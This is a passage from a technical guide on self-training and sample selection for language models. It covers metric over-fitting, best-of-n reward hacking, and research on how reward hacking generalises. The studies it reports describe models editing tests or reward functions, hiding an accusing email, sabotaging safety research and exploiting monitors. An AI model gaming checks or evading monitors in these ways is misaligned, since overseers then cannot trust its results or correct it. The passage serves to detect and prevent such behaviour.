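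*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) found that true quality fell under strong optimisation, even though similar reward models appear to have light tails. Dependence between error and true quality may explain this. Kwa and colleagues suggest that outputs with large errors may also have features that people dislike.

### Training on translations chosen by a metric

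The clearest measurements come from machine translation, because researchers can select with one automatic metric and evaluate with others. In *MBR and QE Finetuning*, Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023) trained a small English-to-German model (375 million parameters) on its own selected translations. The model wrote 256 translations of each sentence, and the researchers selected one using either of two methods.

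Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection picked the translation closest to the others according to BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference. Quality estimation (QE) selection instead picked the translation with the highest score from MetricX-XXL-QE, a learned metric that compares a translation with the source sentence. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the chosen translations of about 30,000 sentences.

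The table shows changes from the base model. The "Decoding" rows show the results of selecting from 256 translations of each test sentence, with no training. The "Training" rows show results for the fine-tuned model, which writes one translation by beam search, a standard method that keeps a few likely partial translations at each step.

| Method | BLEURT | MetricX-XXL | COMET20 |
|---|---|---|---|
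| Decoding, MBR with BLEURT | +4.31 | +1.77 | +1.56 |
| Training, MBR with BLEURT | +0.56 | −0.16 | +0.23 |
| Decoding, QE | +1.23 | +2.40 | +1.42 |
| Training, QE | +0.46 | +0.73 | +1.84 |

The metrics use different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. In decoding, each method gained most on its own metric or, for QE, on a closely related metric trained on the same human judgements. Training on MBR outputs kept only 13% of the BLEURT gain from MBR decoding. Training on QE outputs kept 30% of the MetricX-XXL gain but improved COMET20 more than QE decoding did. This may be because the model learned what the chosen translations had in common but did not learn many of the metric's one-off errors.

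The evidence from COMET20 is weaker for MBR, because COMET20 and BLEURT were trained on the same human judgements and may share errors. Finkelstein and colleagues also used BLEURT to choose checkpoints, even in the QE runs, so BLEURT wasn't a fully independent test of those runs either.

Nine professional translators marked errors in the output of five systems, with 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor ones and 0.1 for minor punctuation. The base model averaged 1.42 error points per segment, and QE selection during decoding reduced this to 1.29. Fine-tuning on human translations reduced it to 1.18. Training that fine-tuned model further on its own QE-selected translations reduced it to 1.10, and using selections from PaLM-2, a larger model, reduced it to 1.09. Self-training therefore lowered the error score by about 7%, though the paper gives no margin of error. Still, the translators'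 ratings showed an improvement, as the metrics did. The translators did not rate the models trained by MBR.

PaLM-2 shows stronger signs of over-fitting during decoding. Choosing its translations by QE raised MetricX-XXL from 83.59 to 84.29 but lowered COMET20 from 63.23 to 60.86. The same happened in Japanese. It isn't certain that these outputs were worse, because there are no human ratings of them. Yet the small model scored slightly higher on COMET20 after training on PaLM-2's QE-selected translations (62.35) than after training on its ordinary ones (61.61). Apparently, translations selected by a metric can be over-fitted to it and still be useful training data.

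Using the same metric for training and decoding was riskier. The MBR-trained model scored 58.02 on COMET20 with beam search, 55.21 with MBR decoding using the training metric, and 60.03 with QE decoding. The QE-trained model did slightly better with MBR decoding than with QE decoding. A developer who plans to select among outputs after deployment should therefore use a different criterion from the one used to choose the training data.

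A second round of QE training on the same sentences lowered COMET20 from 59.63 to 58.06. Repeated training on the same prompts, or a loss of diversity, is a more likely cause than over-fitting to the selecting metric. If the model had learned to exploit that metric, its MetricX-XXL score should have risen, but it fell to slightly below the base model's.

Choosing from 256 translations instead of 32 also brought little benefit. The selected translations improved, but the model trained on them did no better.

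### How much MBR decoding over-fits

In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) measured over-fitting across many settings, but didn't train a model on the results. A 418-million-parameter model generated 256 German translations of each English sentence, and MBR compared each translation with 4, 32 or 256 other samples, called pseudo-references. They used each of five metrics in turn as the utility.

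The paper's off-target score is the average result over every metric except the one used for selection, with each metric's results first expressed as standard deviations from that metric's average across the settings. The unselected baseline scores 0.02.

| Utility | Pseudo-references | Change in utility | Change in BLEU | Off-target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 4 | +5.43 | −2.65 | −0.20 |
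| BLEURT | 256 | +7.36 | −1.38 | 0.36 |
| COMET | 4 | +7.23 | −1.29 | 0.55 |
| COMET | 256 | +8.00 | −0.50 | 0.88 |
| BLEU | 256 | +0.90 | +0.90 | 0.08 |

When BLEURT was the utility, with four pseudo-references, the BLEURT score rose by 5.4 points but the off-target score fell below the baseline, which is clear over-fitting. A faster approximation of MBR with 32 pseudo-references over-fitted even more. It raised whichever metric was the utility, BLEURT or COMET, by nearly 4 points, but the off-target score fell to almost −0.5. Some settings had even lower off-target scores, but in several of them the metric used for selection fell too, so the cause was noisy selection rather than over-fitting.

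The off-target score is an average, so it can improve even when one metric gets worse. With BLEURT and 256 pseudo-references, it improved although BLEU fell by 1.4 points. COMET's high off-target score is also partly due to COMETKiwi, a related metric that rose by almost 5 points.

Using more pseudo-references improved the off-target score in every comparison, because it makes each translation's average similarity less noisy. Soetedjo and colleagues also argue, plausibly, that a larger search gives MBR more opportunities to exploit a metric, but their experiment doesn't test this because they always chose from 256 candidates.

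Their correction works on the table of similarity scores, with a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference:

1. Standardise all the scores with one mean and one standard deviation.
2. Use singular value decomposition to write the table as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size. Each pattern is one list of row values multiplied by one list of column values.
3. Keep the largest one, two or three patterns and discard the rest as noise.
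4. Pick the candidate with the highest average in the rebuilt table.

With BLEURT as the utility, 256 pseudo-references and one pattern kept, the correction raised the off-target score by 0.21 and BLEU by 0.56 points, and lowered BLEURT by 1.0. It recovered less than half of the BLEU loss and left most of the BLEURT gain. Keeping more patterns reduced the benefit, and the method didn't help when BLEU was the utility. The correction probably wouldn't remove a bias shared by the whole table, since that bias would be part of the largest patterns. Soetedjo and colleagues collected no human ratings and didn't test whether the corrected choices make better training data.

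A utility can also have a flaw that is visible from its formula. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, selected annotations that mark errors in translations. When the comparison annotation marks no errors, the standard similarity score gives zero to any annotation that marks one, even a trivial one. They designed a gradual score instead and trained a model to reproduce the new choices in one pass. Selection clearly improved the new score against human annotations, but results on other measures were more mixed, generally matching or beating the alternatives. Those other measures are better evidence because the new score was both the utility and the main test for marked errors.

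### True quality against n

With graded scores, true quality can rise and then fall as n grows. Suppose an output's true quality equals its rank under the utility, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, except in the top 5%, where quality falls in a straight line from 0.95 to 0. The best-of-n winner's average true quality is then 0.48 for n = 1, 0.72 for n = 6, 0.63 for n = 16 and 0.28 for n = 64. Its average rank keeps rising, from 0.50 to 0.98.

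*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that the curve for true quality has at most one turning point, assuming that no two outputs tie and that true quality depends on the utility's ranking in the same way at every n. The paper describes reward hacking, in which true quality rises and then falls, as inevitable, but the theorem also allows quality to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall first and then rise.

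The researchers first tested an artificial case. A language model wrote 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt, and the researchers deliberately made the utility wrong for the top-scoring responses. As expected, true reward rose and then fell as n increased. They then fitted small reward models to preferences generated by a larger one, whose score they treated as the truth. In several of these runs, the larger model's score also rose and then fell. In others, the small model's scores conflicted with the larger model's from the start, so any selection lowered the larger model's score.

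A softened best-of-n limits the fall in true reward. It draws n samples and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λr), so λ plays the role of 1/β. As λ grows, the choice approaches ordinary best-of-n. When the utility was wrong for the top 5% of responses, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached roughly 50.

Softening matters most when n is large. In the invented example above, a large pool with λ = 7 gives a true quality of 0.70, far better than 0.28 for best-of-64. But best-of-6 gives 0.72 with much less sampling, so a developer who can choose n freely may not need softening. Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. This comes very close to the optimal tradeoff between measured reward and KL divergence, but it too needs a limit on the average number of samples.

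Finding the best n or λ requires some true scores, or scores from a more reliable judge. One batch is enough to draw the whole curve. If N base-model outputs for a prompt have ranks Fᵢ and true scores vᵢ, the expected true quality of best-of-n is approximately

(1/N) · Σ n · Fᵢⁿ⁻¹ · vᵢ.

The estimate becomes noisy at large n because only the top few outputs get much weight. With 1,000 outputs, it is about as precise as an equally weighted average of 440 outputs at n = 4, but of only 31 at n = 64.

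### What carries over to exact checks

These experiments used fitted metrics, fitted reward models or errors the researchers created. They don't show that a model will over-fit to an answer key in the same way. A pass/fail score has bounded errors, so it can't produce the heavy-tailed result, and its threshold can't rise above a pass.

Drawing more samples (a larger n) for one prompt doesn't cause a rise and fall either, because picking at random among the passing samples has the same target distribution for any n. Over a whole set of prompts, a larger n can still increase the share of false accepts, because more of the hard prompts then produce a passing sample. Repeated training can also make an exploit more common.

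Graded program scores are more vulnerable to over-fitting. If the utility is a program's speed-up, a timing fault can produce an apparent 10,000-fold gain, which real improvements can't match. Capping the score keeps such errors from dominating, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can remove useful information when large true values matter, as with financial returns.

Human ratings also contain random noise, so selecting the best of 16 samples by one rater's score exaggerates the gain, just as selecting by a noisy metric does.

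### Control scores for generated molecules

Drug designers face the same problem when they use a fitted classifier to predict whether a molecule will act on a biological target. In *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) split the known activity data in half and trained three classifiers. The first, trained on one half, supplied the utility. The second was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and the third on the other half. Scores from the second and third classifiers served as controls and never guided the generator.

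As optimisation continued, the utility rose more than the control scores. A gap between the two classifiers trained on the same data suggests over-fitting to quirks of one fitted model. If the score from the classifier trained on the other half of the data is lower still, that suggests over-fitting to quirks of the data. The result is directly relevant to training a model on its own highest-utility samples, because one of the generators was a network repeatedly fine-tuned on its own highest-scoring molecules.

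Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and Avoiding Failure Modes in Goal-Directed Generation of Small Molecules*, disputed that optimisation causes the gap between utility and control scores. They found that the classifiers behind these scores already disagreed on existing molecules before any optimisation. With more suitable classifiers, the generated molecules scored well on both the utility and the controls. A gap after training therefore doesn't prove that training caused it. To judge training's effect, a developer needs to know how large the gap was among the base model's own high-scoring outputs. A molecule may not work even when the classifiers agree, because they can share errors that only a laboratory test would reveal.

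### Detecting over-fitting and deciding when to stop

The test needs a second criterion that plays no part in selecting samples, choosing checkpoints or tuning settings. It should make different mistakes from the utility. For an answer key, this could be a review of the full reasoning, and for a learned metric, a metric trained on different judgements. The procedure is:

1. Set aside prompts that training never uses.
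2. Score the base model's outputs on them with both criteria, and calculate the correlation r between the two scores.
3. After each round, or for each n under consideration, draw fresh outputs for the same prompts and score them with both criteria.
4. Express each gain in standard deviations of the base model's scores, and plot both gains against n or the round number.
5. Stop when the second criterion no longer clearly improves, and keep the last model that did improve.

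If the utility and the second criterion have a roughly linear relation with correlation r, selection that raises the utility by g standard deviations should raise the second criterion by r · g standard deviations, so the expected gap is (1 − r) · g. In the noise example, measured utility and true quality have a correlation of 0.71. Choosing the best of 16 samples raises measured utility by 1.77 standard deviations and true quality by 1.25, as the formula predicts. A gap that grows faster than this is a warning that selection or training is favouring errors in the utility.

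The following figures are invented. The correlation is 0.6. Each round has one fresh output for each of 800 prompts, so the standard error of a change between rounds is about 0.05.

| Round | Utility gain | Expected gain on second criterion | Measured gain on second criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.90 | 1.14 | 0.62 |
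| 5 | 2.10 | 1.26 | 0.45 |

Suppose the developer decides in advance to continue only if the second criterion improves by more than two standard errors (0.10). It rises by 0.26 in round 2, so training continues. It rises by only 0.05 in round 3, so the developer stops and keeps the model from round 2. The last two rows show the results of further training. Based on the utility alone, the developer would have trained for all five rounds.

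If both scores fall, as they did after the second QE round in translation, the cause is more likely damage from training or a lack of new prompts than over-fitting to the utility, so changing the utility probably wouldn't help.

Raters who didn't rate the training samples should then compare the chosen model's outputs with the base model's on new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. About 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60%, and about 780 give the same chance for a preference of 55%. This last check matters because the second criterion is noisy, so when it is used to choose the best of several rounds, the winning round's score on it will tend to be too high.

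## How exploits of the check spread, even from clean samples

Over-fitting makes outputs worse on the scored task, but selection can also change how a model behaves on other tasks, because fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in a selected sample and most checks score only a few of them. A solution to a mathematics problem might have 300 tokens, of which two are the final answer. The training loss sums the log-probabilities of all 300, so over 99% of its terms come from reasoning, layout and wording that the answer key doesn't cover. If the selected samples share a way of reasoning, the model learns that way of reasoning too.

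### How an unscored habit spreads

Selection favours a habit whenever samples with it pass more often than samples without it, just as the raters' slight preference favoured retrievers in the dog-picture example. Suppose 10% of a model's solutions include reasoning about how the code will be graded. These solutions pass 60% of the time, because some of them exploit a flaw in the tests, while solutions without such reasoning pass 30% of the time. If the model learns to reproduce the proportions among the samples that passed, and the pass rates stay the same, the share of solutions with this reasoning rises to 18% after one round, 31% after two and 47% after three.

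Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. A particular hack works only where its flaw exists, but a habit of thinking about the grader can lead to hacks on many tasks. Removing every hack from the training data may not remove this habit, because the remaining samples can include ones where the model considered a hack and then wrote an honest solution.

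### Experiments from 2024

The first evidence that selected hacks generalise came from models now several generations old. In *Reward Hacking Behavior Can Generalize across Tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of questions where the score favoured a bad answer. Two sets rewarded agreement with a user's opinion or factual mistake. A third rewarded telling a person what they believed had happened instead of what actually had, and the last showed the model how many points each answer would earn. The model reasoned in a scratchpad that did not affect the score. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers drew five answers per prompt, kept the highest-scoring one, and fine-tuned the model on 100 of the kept answers from each set.

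They then tested the model on four kinds of task that it had not trained on and that allowed more serious hacks. The model could choose an unethical action that would win approval, choose one that would earn it a reward, prefer code that merely satisfied faulty tests, or hide an email that accused it of wrongdoing. On average, it hacked 2.6 times as often as before training. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on the email task to 19 points on the code task. A sample of its reasoning, labelled by GPT-4 Turbo, also showed more attention than before to what the user believed and to how the answer would be evaluated.

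The 2.6-fold figure compares the model before and after training, so some of the increase may come from fine-tuning in general. In a separate experiment, even training on honest answers made the model hack more often in most settings. Training on hacks written by GPT-4 raised the rate further, to between 1.3 and 2 times that of the best comparison model.

The best-controlled test trained two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the model's own answers, one on 500 that agreed with the user and the other on 500 unfiltered answers to the same kind of question. The copy trained on selected answers hacked more on every set except the code and email tasks. This suggests that selection itself can spread hacking to some tasks. The main experiment made hacking unusually easy to learn, since every training prompt had a flaw and the tasks were simple multiple-choice questions.

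*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) studied a curriculum of tasks that models could game. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) summarises this line of work as showing that reinforcement learning on such tasks can lead models to much more serious behaviour, such as editing their own reward function or altering a checklist to look more successful. The models in that work were trained to be helpful but not to be harmless. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o, o1-preview and smaller versions of both could game tasks without the curriculum, by trying repeatedly and reflecting on the results. When the researchers used such attempts as the samples for expert iteration, GPT-4o-mini may have been more likely to learn gaming than with ordinary sampling. How a developer draws samples can therefore matter, as well as how they select them.

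### What later work confirmed

Later studies found similar generalisation in newer models, but also large differences between them. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless hacks, such as poor answers that scored well because they contained phrases the grader rewarded. They used 1,073 dialogues covering 35 low-stakes tasks, after filtering out lies, dangerous advice and other harmful content. The models still learned to hack in new ways, and some became misaligned more broadly. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models that learned to hack during reinforcement learning on coding tasks could later sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

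*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how hacks can get through an ordinary filter and spread later. The researchers set arithmetic puzzles as coding tasks in which the model could edit both its solution and the test, so it could pass the test without solving the puzzle. A hidden check showed whether it had solved the puzzle. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the visible test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks.

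The researchers then trained eight models on new puzzles with GRPO, using the visible test as the score. Only two learned to hack without fine-tuning on the o4-mini solutions. The researchers fine-tuned the other six on those solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning. Two of the six, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, then hacked in more than 96% of their solutions in the final evaluation. Immediately after fine-tuning, the hacking rate had been close to zero, so an evaluation at that point would have missed the problem.

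Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, hardly hacked at all, and two smaller models had hacking rates below 20%. The hacking rate also depended on the share of hacks in the training data. With 2,000 training samples, Qwen2.5-3B reached a hacking rate of about 19% when 5% of the samples were hacks, and about 45% to 52% when the share was 10% or 20%. This wasn't self-training, because the solutions came from a different model, but the researchers selected them with the same kind of pass/fail filter.

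Writing style can spread in the same way. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on answers a teacher model had written to satisfy a scoring rubric, then used reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge. After 600 steps, 75.2% of the answers mentioned the rubric or praised their own correctness, structure or length. When the researchers told the judge to give no credit for such claims, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A model first trained on its own outputs with guidance from a teacher made these claims in only 1.7% of answers, and its score barely changed under the stricter judge.

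### More hacking from samples without hacks

In 2025, researchers made a model hack more by training it only on honest solutions. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so a program could pass every test only by handling the faulty case specially.

The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers added an instruction to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing the solution. With this instruction, the model hacked 28% of the time.
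2. They drew ten solutions per problem, preferred honest ones, and discarded any hacks that were left. A language model judged the solutions, and the researchers also inspected the data by hand, removing two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 samples.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model with the original instruction still in the prompt. For another copy, they removed the instruction but kept the same solutions.
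4. They tested both copies on new problems of the same kind, with and without the instruction.

The copy trained with the instruction hacked less than the original model, as expected after training on honest solutions. The copy trained without it hacked significantly more than the original, even though every final answer in its training data was honest.

The researchers think this happened because training also reinforced the reasoning in the samples. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified one test as wrong. The instruction had prompted this reasoning, but it was absent from the training prompt, so the model learned to reason this way without it.

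An invented example shows how this can raise the hacking rate. Suppose a model normally plans around the tests in 10% of its solutions and half of those plans end in a hack, so it hacks in 5% of its solutions. With the instruction, it plans around the tests in 60% of its solutions and hacks in 30%. After the researchers remove the hacks, 43% of the remaining solutions still contain such a plan. If the model learns to plan that often and still carries out half its plans, its hacking rate rises to 21%.

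A model that fit the training data perfectly would never hack, since no plan in the data ends in a hack. The increase therefore depends on the model learning the plans faster than it learns not to carry them out. This is plausible because honest answers were already common, so training on them changed little, while unprompted talk about the tests was probably rarer. One commenter on the experiment offered a similar explanation, and another expected much longer training to reduce hacking again.

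Results from other models fit this account. Training without the instruction on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions made GPT-4o hack more, but it reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

Some commenters objected that the samples weren't really clean. A few traces openly discussed working around the faulty test before giving an honest answer, and one commenter said the result would be only slightly surprising if all the traces did this. The researchers read ten random traces and found two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. The filter might also have left mostly problems that were hard to hack, but the researchers drew ten solutions per problem, so they could keep honest solutions to problems that were easier to hack too.

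The objection is a fair criticism of the word "perfect", since only the outcomes had perfect labels. It also supports the practical conclusion, because a filter that checks only answers lets these traces through. Training on the answers alone, or rewriting the reasoning, would show how much of the effect comes from the traces. The researchers agreed that both tests would be valuable but had not run them. They had seen the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think it explains why leading models hack.

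### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the reasoning may not be enough, because a trait can spread through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic setup. A teacher model is instructed to love cats, for example, and then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers keep only the correctly formatted numbers and fine-tune a student model on them, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the teacher's.

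The original study found the same effect with code and reasoning traces. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the study's filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data, yet the trait still passed through.

Researchers agree that transfer is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason. Under certain conditions, a training step on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights toward the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared initial weights are necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that shared weights help a great deal but aren't necessary.

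Tang and colleagues trained many students under different settings and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a control group. When the teacher and student were the same model, this happened in 97% of runs for one family of small models and 86% for another. When they differed in initial weights, training data, size or architecture, it happened in 14% to 48% of runs. The effects were also much smaller. Among the successful runs in the first family, the probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35 percentage points when the models were the same, and by 6 points at most when they differed in initial weights or the order of their training data.

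The training method and prompt matter too. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest when they used LoRA with a moderate number of added weights, and that it disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. In one case, the student named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of answers with the training prompt, but only 12.9% with no system prompt. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile product of LoRA. Tang and colleagues disagree because they got transfer when training a whole network. But their network had only 160 million parameters, while the main model in the other study had 7 billion, so full training may still prevent transfer in larger models.

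When a model trains on its own samples, the teacher and student are the same model, which is the most favourable condition for transferring traits. If nothing else changes, the student already has the teacher's traits, so there is nothing new to transfer. The risk arises when the two differ. A developer might draw samples under a special instruction and train without it, as in the experiment with honest solutions. Restarting from the base model after each round also creates a difference, because the base model then trains on samples from the latest model. If the latest model has learned to hack, restarting may not fully remove the tendency, even when every selected sample is honest. No experiment described here has tested this in a sample-select-train loop, and a preference for an animal is much simpler than a tendency to hack.

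Subliminal transfer probably does not explain all of the increase in the experiment with honest solutions. GPT-4o-mini's samples also increased hacking in other models when the researchers removed the instruction, and GPT-4o-mini's reasoning openly discussed the tests. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so subliminal transfer may have contributed.

### Filtering hacks out and penalising them

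A developer can drop samples that look like hacks or train against them. In December 2025, researchers compared these approaches on programming problems with a deliberate flaw that let the model replace the official test with one of its own. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its solutions. It learned the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO, and after training it hacked 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, it wrote a correct solution but also tried to replace the test.

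The researchers then used a monitor to flag hacks during training. In some runs they removed flagged samples from the update, and in others they lowered the samples' scores. With a perfect monitor, both methods worked well, and the models solved more problems than one trained without the flaw. Removing the samples left a hacking rate of 0.9%, while lowering their scores reduced it to about zero.

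The filter caught every hack, but correct solutions that also tried to replace the test stayed in the training data and became more common. This risk applies directly to positive-only training, which can drop a bad sample but can't make it less likely. A stricter filter could also drop correct solutions that contain an attempted hack, if the developer knows how to recognise them.

Real monitors make mistakes, and the results depended on which mistakes they made:

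- With labels that were right 90% of the time, the penalty left an average hacking rate of 15%, because one of the three runs learned the exploit.
- A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations was right only 80% of the time, but the penalty based on it prevented hacking in all three runs. Perhaps it also detected early signs of hacking.
- A language-model judge was right 67% of the time in a trial and only about 50% of the time during training.

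Penalties based on inaccurate monitors hurt coding performance more than filters based on the same monitors, because the penalties also make good solutions less likely. In some runs, the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor itself.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, developed a filter that fits positive-only training especially well. It groups samples by how each would change the model:

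1. For each sample, calculate the gradient that would make its reasoning more likely, using small sets of added weights in five layers of the network.
2. Compress each gradient into a short list of numbers.
3. Divide the samples into two clusters with similar gradients.
4. Read 16 samples from the centre of each cluster to find out which one contains the hacks.

The researchers used strong language models to simulate the expert who would read these samples. On coding problems with a disguised hint, the method had an F1 score of about 80%, compared with about 10% for a language model that read the reasoning. On logic questions, where a model can guess the right option, the method scored about 80% and the language model about 40%. Using the method to choose samples for fine-tuning reduced hacking and improved performance on the real task. The method works best while hacking is uncommon, because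 the two clusters no longer separate hacks from honest solutions once more than 90% of the samples are hacks.

A KL penalty can also prevent hacking, but sometimes only by stopping the model from learning the task. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning hacked at a rate of 49.8% under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade hacking. A strong KL penalty reduced hacking, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's. A different penalty that the paper proposes suppressed hacking and kept the improvement in accuracy.

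### Predicting when hacking will start

Developers could also choose training settings that delay hacking. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) presents a simulator for predicting when hacking will start, before a full training run. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's samples are hacks.

For each prompt, the simulator stores the probabilities that the model will write a correct solution, a hack or something else. At every step it draws simulated outcomes and updates the probabilities, roughly according to

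new probabilities ∝ α · (old probabilities) + β,

where α strengthens or weakens existing behaviour on a prompt and β carries over what the model has learned from others. Both depend on the outcomes of that step. A few small training runs provide the data for estimating them.

The researchers fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new settings, with a typical error of 11.3%. Estimating the onset from five actual runs of the larger model gave an error of 23.5%, because the onset varies a lot between runs. The simulator also ranked the settings well, with a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and actual order.

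A higher hacking rate before training did not necessarily mean that hacking took off earlier. Drawing more samples per prompt tended to make hacking start earlier, probably because it gives the model more chances to find a rare exploit. When the check has a flaw, the extra samples that help a model solve hard problems therefore also tend to make it hack sooner.

Starting with easy problems also tended to make hacking begin sooner. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems until the end, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. False accepts make up a larger share of the selected samples on hard prompts for the same reason.

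The researchers used the simulator to choose four new ways of ordering the problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones, and the rate of honest correct solutions before hacking began was 4.7% higher in relative terms. This leaves more time for useful training but doesn't remove the flaw. The method also requires a reliable way to recognise hacks, and the new run must use prompts from the same collection as the small runs. All the runs used GRPO, so the predictions may not carry over to positive-only training.

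### Telling the model that hacking is acceptable

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, allows the hacks but tries to stop them from causing wider misalignment. Developers add a training instruction saying that hacking is acceptable, then remove it after training. The instruction makes hacks more likely responses, so training on hacks has to change the model's general behaviour less. This is almost the reverse of the experiment with honest solutions, where removing the instruction made the reasoning about tests less likely, so training had to change the model more.

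In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested inoculation prompting on Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests until it hacked almost every time. They then measured misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, using simulated conversations and situations in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models that learned to hack without the inoculation instruction became more misaligned, but those that learned to hack with it scored about the same as models that had never hacked.

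They also tested whether a developer could get this protection in advance, without controlling the later training. They fine-tuned the model on about 56,000 artificial documents presenting hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model then described hacking favourably, defended that view in debates and rated its own hacks more highly. But during reinforcement learning it learned to hack faster, and afterwards its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

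Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents changed what the model said but didn't break the existing link between hacking and bad behaviour, and may even have strengthened it. Another set of documents, which linked hacking to a particular style of moral reasoning, did affect later behaviour as intended. Creating a new association therefore seems easier than removing an old one. The experiment used one model and one set of coding problems, so a larger or more specific set of documents might still break the link.

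The evidence for inoculation prompting is mixed. MacDiarmid and colleagues found it the most reliable of the remedies they tested against wider misalignment, but Golechha and colleagues (2026) saw no measurable benefit in a replication with other models. In the December 2025 comparison, which measured hacking after the researchers had removed the instruction, inoculation prompting gave only modest protection, with large differences between runs and some loss of performance. That comparison didn't measure wider misalignment, so it doesn't contradict the positive results.

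### What to check in practice

The developer should first record the full prompt behind every sample, including any system instructions. If the training prompt will be different, the developer should also train a small comparison model with the original prompt and test both models for hacking. This comparison is needed even when the removed instruction looks harmless, such as "make sure all the tests pass", because removing it can teach the model to focus on the tests without being asked.

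The developer should also read the reasoning in selected samples, count how often it mentions tests, grading or ways to satisfy a checker, and compare that rate with the rate in what the model writes under the training prompt before training. A large difference shows what the model is about to learn. Where a prompt might contain a hint, the developer can replace it with a wrong one to see whether the solution depends on the hint. Wang, Pham and colleagues used this test to label hacks whose reasoning looked sound. Random reading can still miss rare hacks, so the sample sizes given for auditing false accepts apply here too.

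Finally, the developer should test the model on tasks outside the training set that contain known flaws and have a separate, reliable check. The tests should use both the usual prompt and one that forbids hacking. They also need many samples, because at a hacking rate of 0.09%, it takes about 3,300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one hack. The developer should repeat the tests after any later reinforcement learning, since the models in *Countdown-Code* hardly hacked until that stage.

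## When to select directly, fit a reward model or use policy gradients

A learned reward model adds little when a program can check every output, because the developer can already score as many samples as the hardware can generate. It is more useful when the scores come from people, because once fitted to a fixed number of human judgements, it can score any number of new samples. However, the developer has to train and run a second network, and the model being trained can learn to exploit that network's errors.

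### What 10,000 ratings buy

Suppose a developer pays for 10,000 ratings and trains on the top-rated 5% of samples. That gives 500 training examples. At three minutes per rating, the rating takes 500 hours, or one hour for each example kept. The next round needs fresh samples from the updated model, so the developer has to pay for another 10,000 ratings. Five rounds take 50,000 ratings and produce 2,500 examples.

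A reward model fitted to the first 10,000 ratings learns from the poor samples as well as the good ones. It can then score a million new samples with no further human work, and the top 5% would be 50,000 examples. These will probably be worse on average than examples selected directly from the ratings, because the reward model makes errors that the raters didn't.

To compare the two effects, suppose that scores and true quality are normally distributed, and that true quality has a correlation of 0.8 with the ratings and 0.6 with the reward model's scores. The top 5% of a normal distribution averages 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by each correlation gives the corresponding gain in true quality.

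| Scorer | Samples scored | Share kept | Training examples | Gain in true quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 1.65 |
| Reward model | 1,000,000 | 5% | 50,000 | 1.24 |
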